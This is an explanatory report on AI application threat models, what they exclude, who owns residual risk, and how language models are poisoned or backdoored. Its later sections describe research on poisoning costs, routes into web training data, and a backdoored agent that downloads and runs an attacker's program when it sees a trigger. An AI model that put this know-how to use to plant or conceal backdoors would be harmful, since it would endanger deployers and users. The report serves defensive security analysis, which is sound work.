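# What AI application threat models leave out, and who owns the security risks that remain

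## Threat models, the parties to an AI application, and residual risk

A threat model is a structured description of what a team is protecting in a system, from whom, against which attacks and under which assumptions. Software developers write one while the design is still easy to change. Threat modeling took shape at Microsoft from about 1999, and developers now apply it to almost any kind of software, including applications built around AI models.

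The team that builds an AI application usually did not train the model inside it and does not own the computers on which the model runs, so it writes a threat model for a system it only partly controls. It makes assumptions about the parts it doesn't control and leaves some attacks out altogether. These omissions, stated or not, are called exclusions. An excluded attack can still happen, and if it does, somebody loses money or data. Whether anybody had committed to preventing it depends on providers' terms, contracts, law and insurance, which are outside the threat model.

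### A retailer's support assistant

An online retailer might put a support assistant on its website. When a customer asks about a late parcel, the assistant, a program that the retailer's developers wrote, looks up passages in the product documents and the customer's record in an order database. It combines these with the question and standing instructions into one block of text, the prompt, and sends it to a large language model (a system trained on large amounts of text to generate text) on a cloud company's machines. Each request includes an API key, a string of characters that the cloud company uses to identify and bill the retailer's account. The model returns either an answer for the customer or a request to run one of the retailer's functions, such as the one that issues refunds.

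Four parties are involved in the retailer's assistant. The model provider trained the model. The platform provider is the cloud company that runs the infrastructure and services through which the retailer uses the model. The application developer is the retailer's software team. The deploying organisation is the retailer as a business, which puts the assistant in front of customers and pays the refunds. The last two belong to one company in this example, though a retailer could also buy its assistant from a software firm. Distinguishing them is useful even within one company, because the developers know how the assistant works and somebody else holds the budget for its losses.

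Cloud companies sell their services in three broad forms. With infrastructure as a service, the provider rents out computers, storage and networks, and the customer installs and runs everything on top. With platform as a service, the provider also runs the operating system and supporting software, and the customer brings code and data. With software as a service, the provider runs a finished application, and the customer only configures it and puts data in. The retailer's arrangement is closest to platform as a service, because its developers write their own code but never touch the machines or the model's files.

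The retailer sees only part of the path from training data to customer. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) divides that path into eight stages. The first is data collection. The second is pretraining, in which the model learns from that data, and the third is further training that shapes how it follows instructions and what it refuses. The fourth is packaging, when the finished model becomes a set of files that move from one place to another. The next three stages take place in the application. They are document retrieval, prompting, and the use of tools such as the refund function. The last stage is deployment and maintenance.

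Natanzi and Tang sort attacks by stage and do not assign the stages to companies, but in the retailer's case the assignment is fairly clear. The first three stages belong to the model provider, which shares packaging with the platform provider. The application developer handles retrieval, prompts and tools, although the model runs on the platform. The platform provider and the retailer share maintenance.

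### What a threat model contains

Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* defines an asset as something of value in a system that needs protection. Its examples include passwords, training data, customer trust and the availability of the service. The retailer's assets would include the order database, the refund money, the API key and its customers' goodwill. The model is harder to list as an asset, because someone else owns it and the retailer values its proper behavior rather than the model itself.

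To see how an attacker could reach an asset, the team draws a data-flow diagram. These diagrams vary in style, but *ThreMoLIA* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2025) notes that they all have the same four kinds of element: external entities, processes, data stores, and the data flows between them. The retailer's customer is an external entity, the assistant is a process, and the product documents and the order database are data stores. The hosted model is another process, which the team draws as a single closed box because the team cannot see inside it.

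Some of the arrows cross a trust boundary, a point where data or commands pass between parts of the system that the team trusts to different degrees. Microsoft marks these points because a call that crosses one often needs authentication, and the data may need checking. W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), a draft from the World Wide Web Consortium for people who write web standards, also places a trust boundary where different operational responsibilities meet. By that definition, the line between the retailer's code and the cloud platform is a boundary of ownership as well as of trust. Another boundary lies between the model's reply and the refund function, where text that a customer may have influenced can trigger a refund.

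Practitioners disagree about how much to write down about attackers. Jedrzejewski and colleagues quote a definition of threat modelling that asks for profiles of potential attackers, with their goals and methods. W3C, in a worked example for the web, deliberately leaves attackers out of the model, because guessing at their limits can leave a team open to an attack it did not foresee. To work out who owns a risk, it is enough to know what access an attacker has, and Natanzi and Tang sort attackers roughly this way. One attacker can only send prompts, as any customer can. Another controls a document that the assistant will later read. Others influenced the training data, perhaps long before the retailer opened its account, or tampered with the model's files, or work as insiders with access to logs and settings. The retailer has some chance of noticing the first two, but it cannot see what attackers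 do to the training data or inside the cloud company.

That leaves the assumptions, the conditions that the threat model takes as true. Microsoft gives some samples of the kind teams make, among them that open-source components contain no malicious code and that cloud services are inherently trustworthy. The retailer's team might write down three:

1. Nobody poisoned the model. Data poisoning means planting or altering data so that a model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants.
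2. The key is secret. An API key is one kind of API credential, a key or token that lets software use a paid or private service in its holder's name, and only the retailer's own software has this one.
3. The host is sound. No attacker controls the machines that run the model, or the software on them.

W3C advises asking what threat appears if each assumption fails. For these three, the threats are that a poisoned model might recommend refunds it should refuse, that a thief with the key could run up charges on the retailer's account, and that an intruder on the host might read the prompts, including customers' order details, or alter the replies.

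The three differ in who can check them. The retailer's developers can find out where they have stored the key and who can read it, but they cannot inspect the training data or the cloud company's servers. Shostack, in a paper on power dynamics in threat modelling, observes that people who did not create a system have different information, skills and choices from those who did. The retailer's team is in both positions, because it created the assistant but not the model.

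### The four questions

Adam Shostack, a consultant who spent nearly a decade at Microsoft, also gave threat modeling its most common procedure, a set of four questions developed between 2006 and 2014. *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) explains why each question is worded as it is.

The first question is "What are we working on?", and the retailer's team answers it with the diagram. Shostack prefers "working on" to "building" because "building" invites a team to analyse the whole product, including finished parts that are expensive to change. If separate teams make a phone app and the server behind it, each should analyse its own part, and ideally the two will then work together to find threats to the whole. This is sensible advice for getting work done, but some threats appear only when the parts come together. Shostack acknowledges that some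 practitioners worry about missing these threats, but argues that as an analysis widens, a team can act on a smaller share of its findings. In the retailer's case, the other teams work for other companies, so collaboration is harder to arrange.

MDN's *Threat modeling*, from a reference site for web developers, recommends learning which parts others will take care of and referring to existing threat models for those parts instead of repeating the work. As a partial substitute, the retailer could do this with its providers' threat models, where it can get them, but it would then inherit their exclusions too.

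To answer the second question, "What can go wrong?", the team goes through the diagram element by element. Many teams use a checklist called STRIDE, which stands for spoofing, tampering, repudiation (doing something and then denying it), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. A team that applies it to the order database will soon find that a customer could pose as another customer to see that person's orders. W3C adds a question about who may be affected, and wants groups to ask "who pays the cost when something goes wrong". A shopper whose address leaks, for example, is affected but had no part in the retailer's threat model.

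The third question is "What are we going to do about it?" Shostack avoided the word "fix" because a team may also redesign the feature, or accept the problem and record why. The last question is "Did we do a good job?" The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, written by fifteen practitioners, softens this to a "good enough" job. At this point a team can return to its assumptions. *Threat Modeling Project*, from the software-security community OWASP, lists assumptions as part of a typical threat model so that people can challenge them later as the threats change.

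### Residual risk and the four treatments

Answering the third question means making a decision about risk, which requires a measure of the risk's size. The usual measure is exposure, the probability of an event multiplied by the loss it would cause. Suppose the retailer's team estimates a 20% chance that someone will talk the assistant into issuing $50,000 of undeserved refunds in the coming year. The exposure is $10,000. The team then adds a control, a technical or organisational measure that lowers a risk: a human must approve any refunds beyond a total of $5,000. If the probability stays the same and the approvals work, the exposure falls to $1,000. That $1,000 is the residual risk, the risk that remains after the chosen controls are in place.

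Official definitions of *residual risk* differ slightly, and the difference matters for threats that a threat model excludes. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has several definitions. One is the portion of risk left after security measures. Another is the risk that remains after an organisation has documented and performed its responses. All the risk from a threat that nobody has considered is residual under the first definition, but not yet under the second, because the organisation has not responded to it.

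There are four ways to treat a risk: avoid it, reduce it, transfer it or accept it. W3C uses "eliminate" instead of "avoid", and NIST uses "mitigate" instead of "reduce". NIST's 2022 report *Prioritizing Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* works through examples with figures.

Avoiding a risk means giving up the activity that causes it. In NIST's example, a manufacturer estimates a 37% chance that an outsider will get into its control systems and spoil $1 million of goods, an exposure of $370,000, so its board forbids connecting those systems to other networks. The retailer could avoid refund fraud through the assistant by removing the assistant's refund function. Reducing a risk means making the event less likely or less harmful, as the approval rule does.

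Transferring a risk shifts some of its consequences to another party, most often an insurer. In NIST's example, a company faces a 10% chance of losing $1.5 million to a natural disaster that cuts communications, so it buys additional insurance. Some consequences, such as the loss of customers' trust, stay with the company regardless of its coverage. W3C says a team that transfers a threat should state who is expected to handle it and why that expectation is reasonable.

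Accepting a risk still requires action, as NIST's example shows. A computer worth $2,000 sits in an unattended reception area and has a 75% chance of being stolen. The owner confirms that it holds no confidential data and accepts the $1,500 exposure. The record cites a dated decision memo with a person's name on it, and the company must keep monitoring the risk.

### Why an exclusion is not a treatment

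Suppose the retailer's team marks model poisoning "out of scope" in its threat model. Teams sometimes have good reasons for doing this, but W3C states, "An out-of-scope decision is not a response strategy." The assistant still runs on the same model, so the retailer has not avoided the risk. The attack is as likely and as harmful as before, and the model provider, which has probably never seen the threat model, has not agreed to take on any of the risk.

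Acceptance is the hard case because one could argue that a company that knows of a threat and carries on has accepted it, whatever its documents call the decision. The 2025 edition of NIST's *Prioritizing Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* gives this view some support, describing a risk that an organisation cannot adequately treat in the current period as "implicitly accepted". Even W3C's draft is not quite consistent, since another passage calls for groups to explicitly accept out-of-scope threats.

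But NIST's 2022 edition excludes "ignore risk" from the available options because it would amount to passive acceptance, and it requires a plan and a report to management even where no treatment is practical yet. One of the definitions in NIST's *risk response* entry requires an "intentional and informed decision" about an identified risk. A silent exclusion does not meet this definition because nobody identified the risk. A stated exclusion meets it only partly, because the team identified the threat but decided only what its document would cover. The developers may not have the authority to accept the risk for the company. NIST notes that many incidents became notorious because senior leaders did not know that managers below them were accepting serious risks.

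The two passages in W3C's draft are consistent if accepting a risk is a separate decision that may accompany excluding it from the threat model. Someone bears any loss either way, but when a risk is only excluded, nobody has decided to bear that loss.

Organisations normally record the owner of each risk in a risk register, which lists risks with their likelihood, impact and chosen response. NIST guidance from December 2025 describes the risk owner in such a register as the party both responsible and accountable for keeping the risk within the organisation's requirements. When several companies are involved, the party responsible for doing the work can be different from the party accountable for the result. In an example from the 2022 report, a cloud provider runs an application, but the risk owner is a business unit at the customer, whose data the application processes.

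For its first assumption, the retailer's team would need to write down what the model provider has committed to do against poisoning and who at the retailer accepts the remaining risk. The responsibility matrices that cloud companies publish may help with the first entry. If the provider has committed to nothing, no insurer covers the loss and nobody at the retailer has signed to accept the risk, the residual risk is unowned, meaning that no party has agreed to reduce it, pay for it or knowingly accept it.

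## How an application threat model decides what to leave out

Few companies publish the threat models of their own products. Most published examples come from consultants and researchers, who wrote them to teach a method or set the bounds of an experiment. These examples aren't a fair sample of industry practice, but they list what they leave out and often explain why, so a reader can check the reasoning.

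### Exclusions in published threat models

An early example is *Threat Modeling LLM Applications*, by GTKlondike, a cybersecurity consultant. AI Village, a community of hackers and data scientists, published it in 2023, when OWASP was starting its list of the ten main risks to LLM applications. GTKlondike's diagram has four elements: outside sources of prompts, the model, the functions that the model can call, and private data. GTKlondike assumes that the surrounding application follows OWASP's standard advice for web software, so ordinary application flaws are out of scope. Denial of service is also out of scope, but GTKlondike doesn't give a reason. Unrestricted access to the model's API is in scope because it was already happening in practice.

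GTKlondike leaves out data poisoning partly because an application-level threat model can assume the model is "complete already". An attacker would also need a developer's access to the training data, or developers would have to accept data straight from untrusted sources, and GTKlondike wanted to see a recent example outside academic research before listing the threat. But GTKlondike also assumes that the application's operator stores conversations to improve future models. Anyone who chats with the application may therefore be supplying training data, which undercuts the assumption that the model is complete. GTKlondike treats the stored conversations only as a privacy problem.

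A year later, *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), written for the security firm NCC Group, also set aside familiar platform risks to concentrate on attacks that machine learning introduces. It kept poisoned training data as one of four attack scenarios, using the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that produced malicious outputs for some users after others gave it malicious inputs. GTKlondike also mentions Tay, but as an old case. In another of nccdavid's examples, an attacker plants samples in training data that a company keeps in badly secured cloud storage. The storage flaw is an ordinary one, so a team that excludes ordinary flaws may never look for it.

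Schwarz (2025), in *Unvalidated Trust*, catalogues 41 patterns in which one part of an LLM system accepts what another part passes to it without checking. Most of them rest on tests with text prompts. Schwarz assumes an attacker who uses only public interfaces and has no access to the model's files, its training data or the provider's infrastructure. Five exclusions follow:

- compromise of cloud infrastructure, hardware or operating systems
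- network-level denial of service
- poisoning during training, and supply-chain compromise
- stress and load testing
- model extraction (copying a model by querying it), reverse engineering and getting around technical protections

Schwarz does not give a reason for each exclusion. The limits on the attacker explain why poisoning and infrastructure are left out. Load testing is excluded because Schwarz was using paid commercial services and had committed not to degrade them. In a passage on disclosure, Schwarz adds that the study did not evaluate billing or account takeover, where a stolen API key would cause harm.

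Palit and Woods (2025) explain their reasoning about attackers more explicitly in *Evaluating the Efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions*, which compares seven tools that filter a model's inputs and outputs. They assume an attacker with an ordinary user's access to a chatbot and little or no knowledge of the model's design or training data. They leave out model poisoning, backdoors (hidden behavior that a chosen trigger sets off) and some computed attacks on prompts, because these take strong technical expertise and significant resources. They base this on Apruzzese and colleagues, who argued that the vast majority of attacks on machine-learning systems use primitive techniques and that researchers' threat models should reflect this.

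The last example is closest to the retailer's situation. In *LLM Adoption*, Cervigni used generative AI to help write a threat model for companies that adopt Azure OpenAI, the service through which Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models. Cervigni assumes a "trusted environment", meaning the underlying infrastructure has baseline security controls. Cervigni also assumes that Microsoft keeps each customer's prompts from other customers and from OpenAI, and that the models themselves store nothing. The only attackers the threat model includes are malicious authorized users and outsiders without accounts.

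Unlike Schwarz or Palit and Woods, Cervigni lists poisoning and supply-chain compromise, and scores both 9.8 out of 10 for severity. The countermeasures include validating all training data and monitoring the training pipeline in real time. A customer could do this for data that it uses to adapt a model, but not for OpenAI's original training. Cervigni doesn't name anybody who would do it there, so those threats are in scope but have no owner.

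The table lists these exclusions. Few authors say who should deal with what they leave out, so "implied" marks a party inferred from the context.

| Threat left out | Source | Reason | Party presumed to cope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary application flaws | GTKlondike | The application follows OWASP's standard advice | Application developer |
| Familiar platform risks | nccdavid | The analysis covers only what machine learning introduces | Application developer and platform provider (implied) |
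| Denial of service | GTKlondike | None given | Nobody |
| Denial of service and load testing | Schwarz | Tests stay within normal use of the service | Platform provider (implied) |
| Poisoned training data | GTKlondike | The model is complete, and no recent real case is known | Whoever trains the model (implied) |
| Poisoned training data and supply-chain compromise | Schwarz | The study covers only how finished models behave | Model provider (implied) |
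| Poisoned models and backdoors | Palit and Woods | The attacker has only a user's access, and the attack takes skill and resources | Nobody |
| Compromised infrastructure, hardware or operating systems | Schwarz | The attacker has only public interfaces | Platform provider (implied) |
| Account takeover and billing abuse | Schwarz | The study evaluates only text generation | Nobody |
| Weak hosting infrastructure | Cervigni | Baseline controls are assumed | Platform provider (implied) |
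| Exposure of prompts to other customers | Cervigni | Isolation is assumed | Platform provider |

### When a reason for leaving a threat out is sound

An application developer usually can't retrain the model or patch the host, so it makes sense not to plan controls inside those components. The developer still has reason to consider threats to them, because it may be possible to limit the damage elsewhere. The retailer's rule that a human approves large refunds works equally well whether a customer has just tricked the model or someone poisoned it years ago. The retailer could also choose a different model.

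Lack of visibility is a separate problem from lack of control, although the two often affect the same components. A customer might have no control over a cloud company's servers and still be able to read an independent auditor's report on them. If such a report exists, or the customer can run a meaningful test from outside, it is reasonable to leave the inside of the component out of the threat model. Outside tests provide only weak evidence about poisoning, because a backdoored model can behave normally until it receives a particular phrase that the testers don't know. When a team can neither see into a component nor test it, they should be less sure about the threat, but an exclusion tends to imply that they are more sure.

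A threat model often leaves out a problem because its author presumes that somebody else owns it. GTKlondike excludes ordinary web flaws for this reason, which is sound if the company has people who look for those flaws and know that they are responsible for them. If the presumed owner is another company, the presumption needs support in writing. Cervigni's assumption about isolation is specific enough for a customer to compare with Microsoft's terms, but "baseline security controls" is too vague because it doesn't specify the controls or the attackers they are meant to stop. The presumed owner may also have its own exclusions, and some vendors decline to fix reported flaws for that reason.

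The judgment that an attacker is unrealistic depends on evidence that can go out of date. Palit and Woods were evaluating prompt filters, so it made sense for them to concentrate on the cheap attacks that such filters are likely to meet. But the cost of poisoning is disputed. Shostack cites an October 2025 study by Souly and colleagues, which found that roughly 250 documents are enough to poison models across a wide range of sizes. Writing that many documents is cheap, though an attacker still has to get them into the training data.

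GTKlondike's version of the argument is that nobody has seen poisoning outside research. This version has another weakness, because victims are much less likely to notice an untriggered backdoor than a stolen key, which produces a bill. A shortage of known cases is therefore better evidence that key theft is rare than that poisoning is. It seems fair to rank poisoning below prompt attacks on current evidence, but a team that does so should record the date of that judgment and review it later.

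Some exclusions come from a study's limits, including legal and ethical ones. Schwarz's exclusions are sound because a researcher with a paid account has no permission to attack the provider's infrastructure, and the paper draws no conclusions about it. The same exclusions cause problems if a product team copies them. Schwarz could exclude load testing because the study only had to describe how models respond to text, but the retailer's customers will notice if the assistant goes down.

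Finally, an author may not mention a threat at all. Cervigni's thirteen threats don't include theft of the customer's own API key, and neither type of attacker covers a dishonest employee at the platform provider. Cervigni may have considered these threats and thought them unimportant, but a reader can't tell. An omission does no harm when the threat doesn't apply to the system, as when an application has no API key to steal. Otherwise it is the hardest kind of exclusion to deal with, because there is no stated assumption to challenge. Comparing several threat models helps. For example, GTKlondike lists unrestricted API access as a threat, so a reader who has seen that list will probably notice the gap in Cervigni's.

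### How the method sets the scope

Authors also leave out threats because of their method, sometimes without deciding to. The STRIDE checklist pairs each kind of threat with the property it damages. Spoofing defeats authentication, tampering damages integrity, and repudiation prevents anyone from tracing an action to the person who took it. Information disclosure breaks confidentiality, denial of service takes away availability, and elevation of privilege gets around authorization.

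The three attacks that the retailer's team assumed away all fit STRIDE's categories. Poisoning is tampering with training data. A thief who uses the retailer's key is spoofing the retailer. An intruder on the host could tamper with replies, read prompts or shut the service down. The diagram excludes these attacks, not the checklist, because a team applies STRIDE only to what it has drawn, and GTKlondike's four elements include no training data, no machines and no place where the application keeps its keys.

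STRIDE is also older than LLMs and has no category for a model that makes things up. Shostack (2026), in *PHANTOM-B*, proposes a companion checklist for the parts of a system that involve an LLM. The name stands for eight threats:

- prompt injection, in which the model treats text from an attacker as instructions
- hallucination, or output at odds with the facts
- anthropomorphization, or expecting the model to behave like a person
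- non-explainable answers
- training issues, including poisoning
- over-reliance on the model
- missing security engineering
- biases

In Shostack's example, a company downloads a model from Hugging Face, a public repository, and runs it behind its own front end. PHANTOM-B applies to the front end and the software that runs the model, and STRIDE applies to the whole system. Shostack compares PHANTOM-B to a photographer's fixed lens, which does one thing well. PHANTOM-B is meant for people who call a model, and it does not cover threats to those who train one.

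Poisoning is on the list anyway, from the caller's point of view. Shostack writes that a caller can't change the training data but can take it into account when choosing a model. So the threat that GTKlondike set aside because the model was complete becomes a question for whoever selects the model. This is an improvement because someone at the retailer does select the model, although it is unclear how much that person could find out about a commercial model's training data.

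The division of labor works only if somebody also does the STRIDE analysis. "Missing security engineering" is on the list partly as a reminder of this. At a company that runs its own copy of a model, one team could in principle do both analyses. The retailer uses a hosted model, so its STRIDE analysis stops at the API. The provider may have analyzed the other side, but with its own diagram and assumptions, perhaps including that customers keep their keys safe.

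In *LLM in the Middle*, Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025) cover more threats by starting from how an organisation uses the model. They review 198 papers on attacks and defenses and relate the threats to use cases, including chatbots, agents, applications that retrieve documents, and models adapted with a company's own data. They then consider design choices, such as where the training data came from, whether the model continues to learn, which software libraries the system uses, and whether it shares infrastructure with others.

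Threat models that cover the whole life cycle, from development to operation, include supply-chain attacks and poisoning from the beginning. They also include some of the ways secrets can leak. For example, a model may repeat API keys it memorized from its training data, and attackers can try to steal a company's secrets through compromised plugins its developers use.

The retailer's assistant would count as a chatbot that retrieves documents and calls tools, on shared infrastructure, with training data of unknown origin. Writing this description brings back two threats that the team had assumed away, since the team now has to ask who protects the shared host and whether the training data was poisoned. The resulting list of threats is long, however, and a small team may get more done with PHANTOM-B's eight threats and a short list of assumptions.

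### What practitioners said about poisoning

Published threat models show how specialists reason. Two surveys, now mainly of historical interest, covered a broader group of people who worked with machine learning.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry*. They described each attack in two sentences, without naming it, and asked how relevant it was and why. Two of the researchers sorted the written answers by reason and counted a reason only where both had assigned it. The most common reason for calling poisoning irrelevant was that outsiders had no access to the data (14 mentions). Other reasons were that the attack did not apply to the respondent's use of machine learning (nine), that anyone was unlikely to attempt it (eight), that humans checked the data (five) and that some other defense was in place (five). The published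 threat models give much the same reasons.

The access argument covers only outsiders. Two respondents reported actual cases of poisoning. In the more detailed one, a partner company's employees, whose job was to label training data, felt threatened by automation and either stalled or sabotaged the work. Two brief, unverified answers are weak evidence of how common poisoning was, but the labeling case shows that the risk can come from people who already have trusted access to the data.

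Some respondents placed responsibility elsewhere, which the researchers categorised as "externalization of responsibility". This was not among the five most frequent reasons for dismissing any of the four attacks that they ranked. That may be because many respondents worked on their organisations' own models and so had fewer outside parties to hold responsible than a company that rents a model.

The follow-up survey tested the access argument more directly. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 practitioners between April and July 2023. Of these, 71.6% said that third parties could not access their training data, and only 6.6% said that the data was public. But among the respondents with inaccessible data, at least 42% used some data from public sources, and 10% took more than three quarters of their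 data from them, while 47.1% used none. An attacker could alter such data at its public source before the company collects it and restricts access to it. In addition, 48.1% of all respondents adapted models that others had trained, which an attacker could poison before the respondents received them.

In this sample, Grosse and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship between knowledge of AI security and who could access the data or the model. They suggest that access may depend instead on the business model, the application or the industry. If so, these companies' exposure resulted partly from decisions made for reasons other than security.

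All of this was self-reported, and the second survey did not go to people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so it offers little evidence about teams like the retailer's, which build on a hosted model and have no training data of their own. The answers also call for some caution because in earlier interviews for *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2021) found that practitioners often confused attacks on machine learning with unrelated security threats. The interviewees thought about security across whole workflows, while most academic research looked at single models. The workflow view is more useful for questions of ownership.

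A more recent user study of industry and academia, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026), asked participants about the STRIDE categories, and they considered information disclosure and data tampering the most critical threats to existing machine-learning models. Poisoning is a form of data tampering, so these participants, at least, weren't dismissing the general category. Two of them thought companies could avoid attacks by following basic security hygiene. That could plausibly prevent attacks through stolen keys or badly secured storage, but it wouldn't help a company whose supplier delivers an already poisoned model.

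### A conclusion with conditions attached

Suppose the retailer's team finishes its threat model and reports that the assistant is acceptably secure. The team has shown only that the assistant is acceptably secure if the three assumptions about the model, the key and the host hold. If one of them fails, the team can't tell from the analysis whether the assistant is secure against the attacks that the failure allows.

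The difference can be large. With the approval rule in place, the team estimated the residual risk of refund fraud at $1,000 a year, which is correct only if the key stays secret. Suppose there is also a 2% chance each year that somebody steals the key, with an average loss of $200,000. This adds $4,000 a year to the expected loss, four times the team's estimate.

A security assumption usually holds because somebody keeps it true. The host is secure as long as the cloud company patches it and controls who can log in, and the key is secret as long as the retailer's developers keep it out of places where others can read it. So each exclusion needs a party who does this work, and who has agreed to do it or at least knows that others depend on it. The retailer also needs a way to hear about failures, since an assumption that held when the team wrote the threat model may not hold a year later.

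The cloud company depends on chip makers, and the chip makers on their own suppliers, so no retailer can find an owner for every condition behind its website. A reasonable place to stop is where the expected loss from a failed assumption is smaller than the cost of asking about it. By that test, the retailer can ignore the chip makers' suppliers, but not the key. Most of this work is also lighter than threat modeling. The team needs to write down who is supposed to keep intruders out of the host and where that party said so, but it doesn't need to analyse how an intruder would get in.

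A more serious objection is that a provider's promise doesn't make an assumption true. A provider can promise to check its training data and still miss poisoned documents. The promise settles who is responsible for checking, and it gives the retailer a commitment to cite if the checks fail. But the retailer still has to accept the risk of failure, insure against it or limit the damage in its own code.

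The party must also be able to do the work. According to *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), developers of AI agents often delegate security to the model itself, through ambiguous prompts, or to end users who cannot fully assess the risks. The retailer would be delegating security to the model if its prompt included an instruction never to issue improper refunds. If an attacker has poisoned the model, that instruction relies on the component the attacker changed.

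## Poisoned training data and tampered models

The retailer's first assumption was that nobody had poisoned its model. An attacker can poison the model at several points before the retailer sends its first prompt, and different organisations could stop the attack at each point.

### From a web page to a running model

Model providers take much of their training text from the public web, either with their own crawlers or from Common Crawl, an organisation that regularly publishes copies of large numbers of web pages. Anyone who can put text on a page that a crawler visits has some chance of getting it into a training set. The model learns from all of this text during pretraining, whether or not it is poisoned. The provider then fine-tunes the model by training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. Outsiders can't tamper with these examples by posting on the web, but contractors often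 write them, and one of them could be an attacker. OWASP's *Development-time threats* describes another route for attackers, through outside software that the provider runs in its training environment.

After training, the provider releases the model as a paid service or as files that anyone can download. People often fine-tune a downloaded model for their own purposes and upload the result. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2026) points out that an attacker can do the same with poisoned data. A company that downloads a fine-tuned model may be trusting an uploader it knows nothing about.

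Some poisoning makes a model worse in general or biases all its answers on a subject. Ordinary testing has a fair chance of finding this because the fault appears whenever a relevant question is asked. A backdoor is harder to find because it has no effect until the input contains its trigger, which can be a phrase, a topic or a style of writing. For example, a backdoored support assistant might apply the refund policy correctly unless a customer types a certain string, and then misapply it.

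An attacker can also tamper with the finished model files instead of the training data. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) separates tampering with a model's code from tampering with its weights, the large tables of numbers that the model learned in training. Malicious code in a model file can run as soon as somebody loads the model, and conventional malware scanners look for it. These scanners are little use against altered weights, because the weights are numbers rather than code.

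Who owns the risk depends on whether the attack came before or after training ended. If the training data was poisoned, every copy of the model is affected, and only the model provider, who is normally expected to govern that data, could have kept the poison out. If someone altered the model files later, the provider still has a clean original, and anyone who stored or loaded the altered copy could have checked it against that original.

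### How many documents a backdoor needs

Earlier research on poisoning pretraining data assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For a large model that is a lot of text, so the attack seemed to get harder as models grew. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the attack's success depended on that share. Most of them worked at the AI company Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute or the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute.

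They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights). They normally used about 20 tokens, or pieces of words, per parameter, so the largest model trained on 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text, each containing an ordinary passage followed by the trigger and then gibberish. A successfully poisoned model would write normally but produce gibberish after the trigger. They trained 72 models in total, with some variation in the amount of clean data and three runs of each combination.

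To measure success, the researchers added the trigger to 300 test prompts and recorded how much the output's perplexity, a standard measure of unpredictability, rose. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. One hundred poisoned documents were too few, but 250 worked at every model size, with rises above 200. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. It was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model, but this gave it no visible protection.

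The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and when the poisoning took place during fine-tuning. In the fine-tuning tests, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect.

This result is a long way from an attack on a retailer. Gibberish is only a nuisance, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether more complicated behavior needs more documents. They also skipped the fine-tuning that a commercial provider would do, and they found that further training on clean text weakened the language-switching backdoor. The figure of 250 documents may also vary, since *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that a model's sensitivity to poison depends on its size and on how far training has progressed. Finally, Souly and colleagues put the documents in the training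 data themselves, while an outsider would have to get them in without direct access.

### Getting poison into the data

An early solution to that problem worked on image datasets. Many of these were lists of web addresses, and everyone who used one downloaded the pictures afresh. Some addresses were on expired domains that anyone could buy. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, calculated that an attacker could have gained control of 0.01% of the images in either of two large datasets for $60. They also showed that the official copies of Wikipedia were made on a predictable schedule. An attacker could edit an article just before it was copied, and the edit would stay in the copy even if a moderator reverted it minutes later.

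Carlini and colleagues told the maintainers of all ten datasets they studied about their findings, and six adopted the recommended defense of publishing a cryptographic hash for each item. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the content changes, so a user can check whether a picture is still the one the maintainer listed, but not whether the original was harmless.

Language models learn mostly from much broader crawls, where an attacker doesn't know in advance which pages will survive the provider's filters. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated the odds for text posted in public comment sections. They found comments on 3.4% of about 182,000 crawled pages. When they replaced real comments with poisoned text in stored copies of such pages, 71.9% of the poisoned text survived the conversion to plain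 text, and 5.5% of that survived the filters of an openly documented training pipeline. Multiplying the three rates gives 0.13%.

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 randomly chosen pages to get 250 documents into the training data, though only about 6,000 of those pages would have comments. Automated posting could easily cover that many pages. But Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real websites, so their estimate doesn't account for spam defenses that weren't visible in the stored pages. Commercial providers may also filter more strictly than the study's pipeline did.

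### Whether the poison survives fine-tuning

Graf and colleagues then trained small models on comments that favored one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. With 0.1% of the training tokens poisoned, their largest model (1.3 billion parameters) preferred the favored company in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. Ordinary fine-tuning shrank this gap from 19 percentage points to less than three, and larger models generally lost more of the effect. A provider's normal training therefore seems to remove much of the effect of poisoning.

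The strongest contrary result of 2026 comes from *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, in which Hu, Hu and colleagues trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that carries out requests by running commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run a program of the attacker's choosing. In one version, the trigger was a rare string that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. In the other, it was any file path containing a particular company's name, so an employee of that company could activate the backdoor with an ordinary request.

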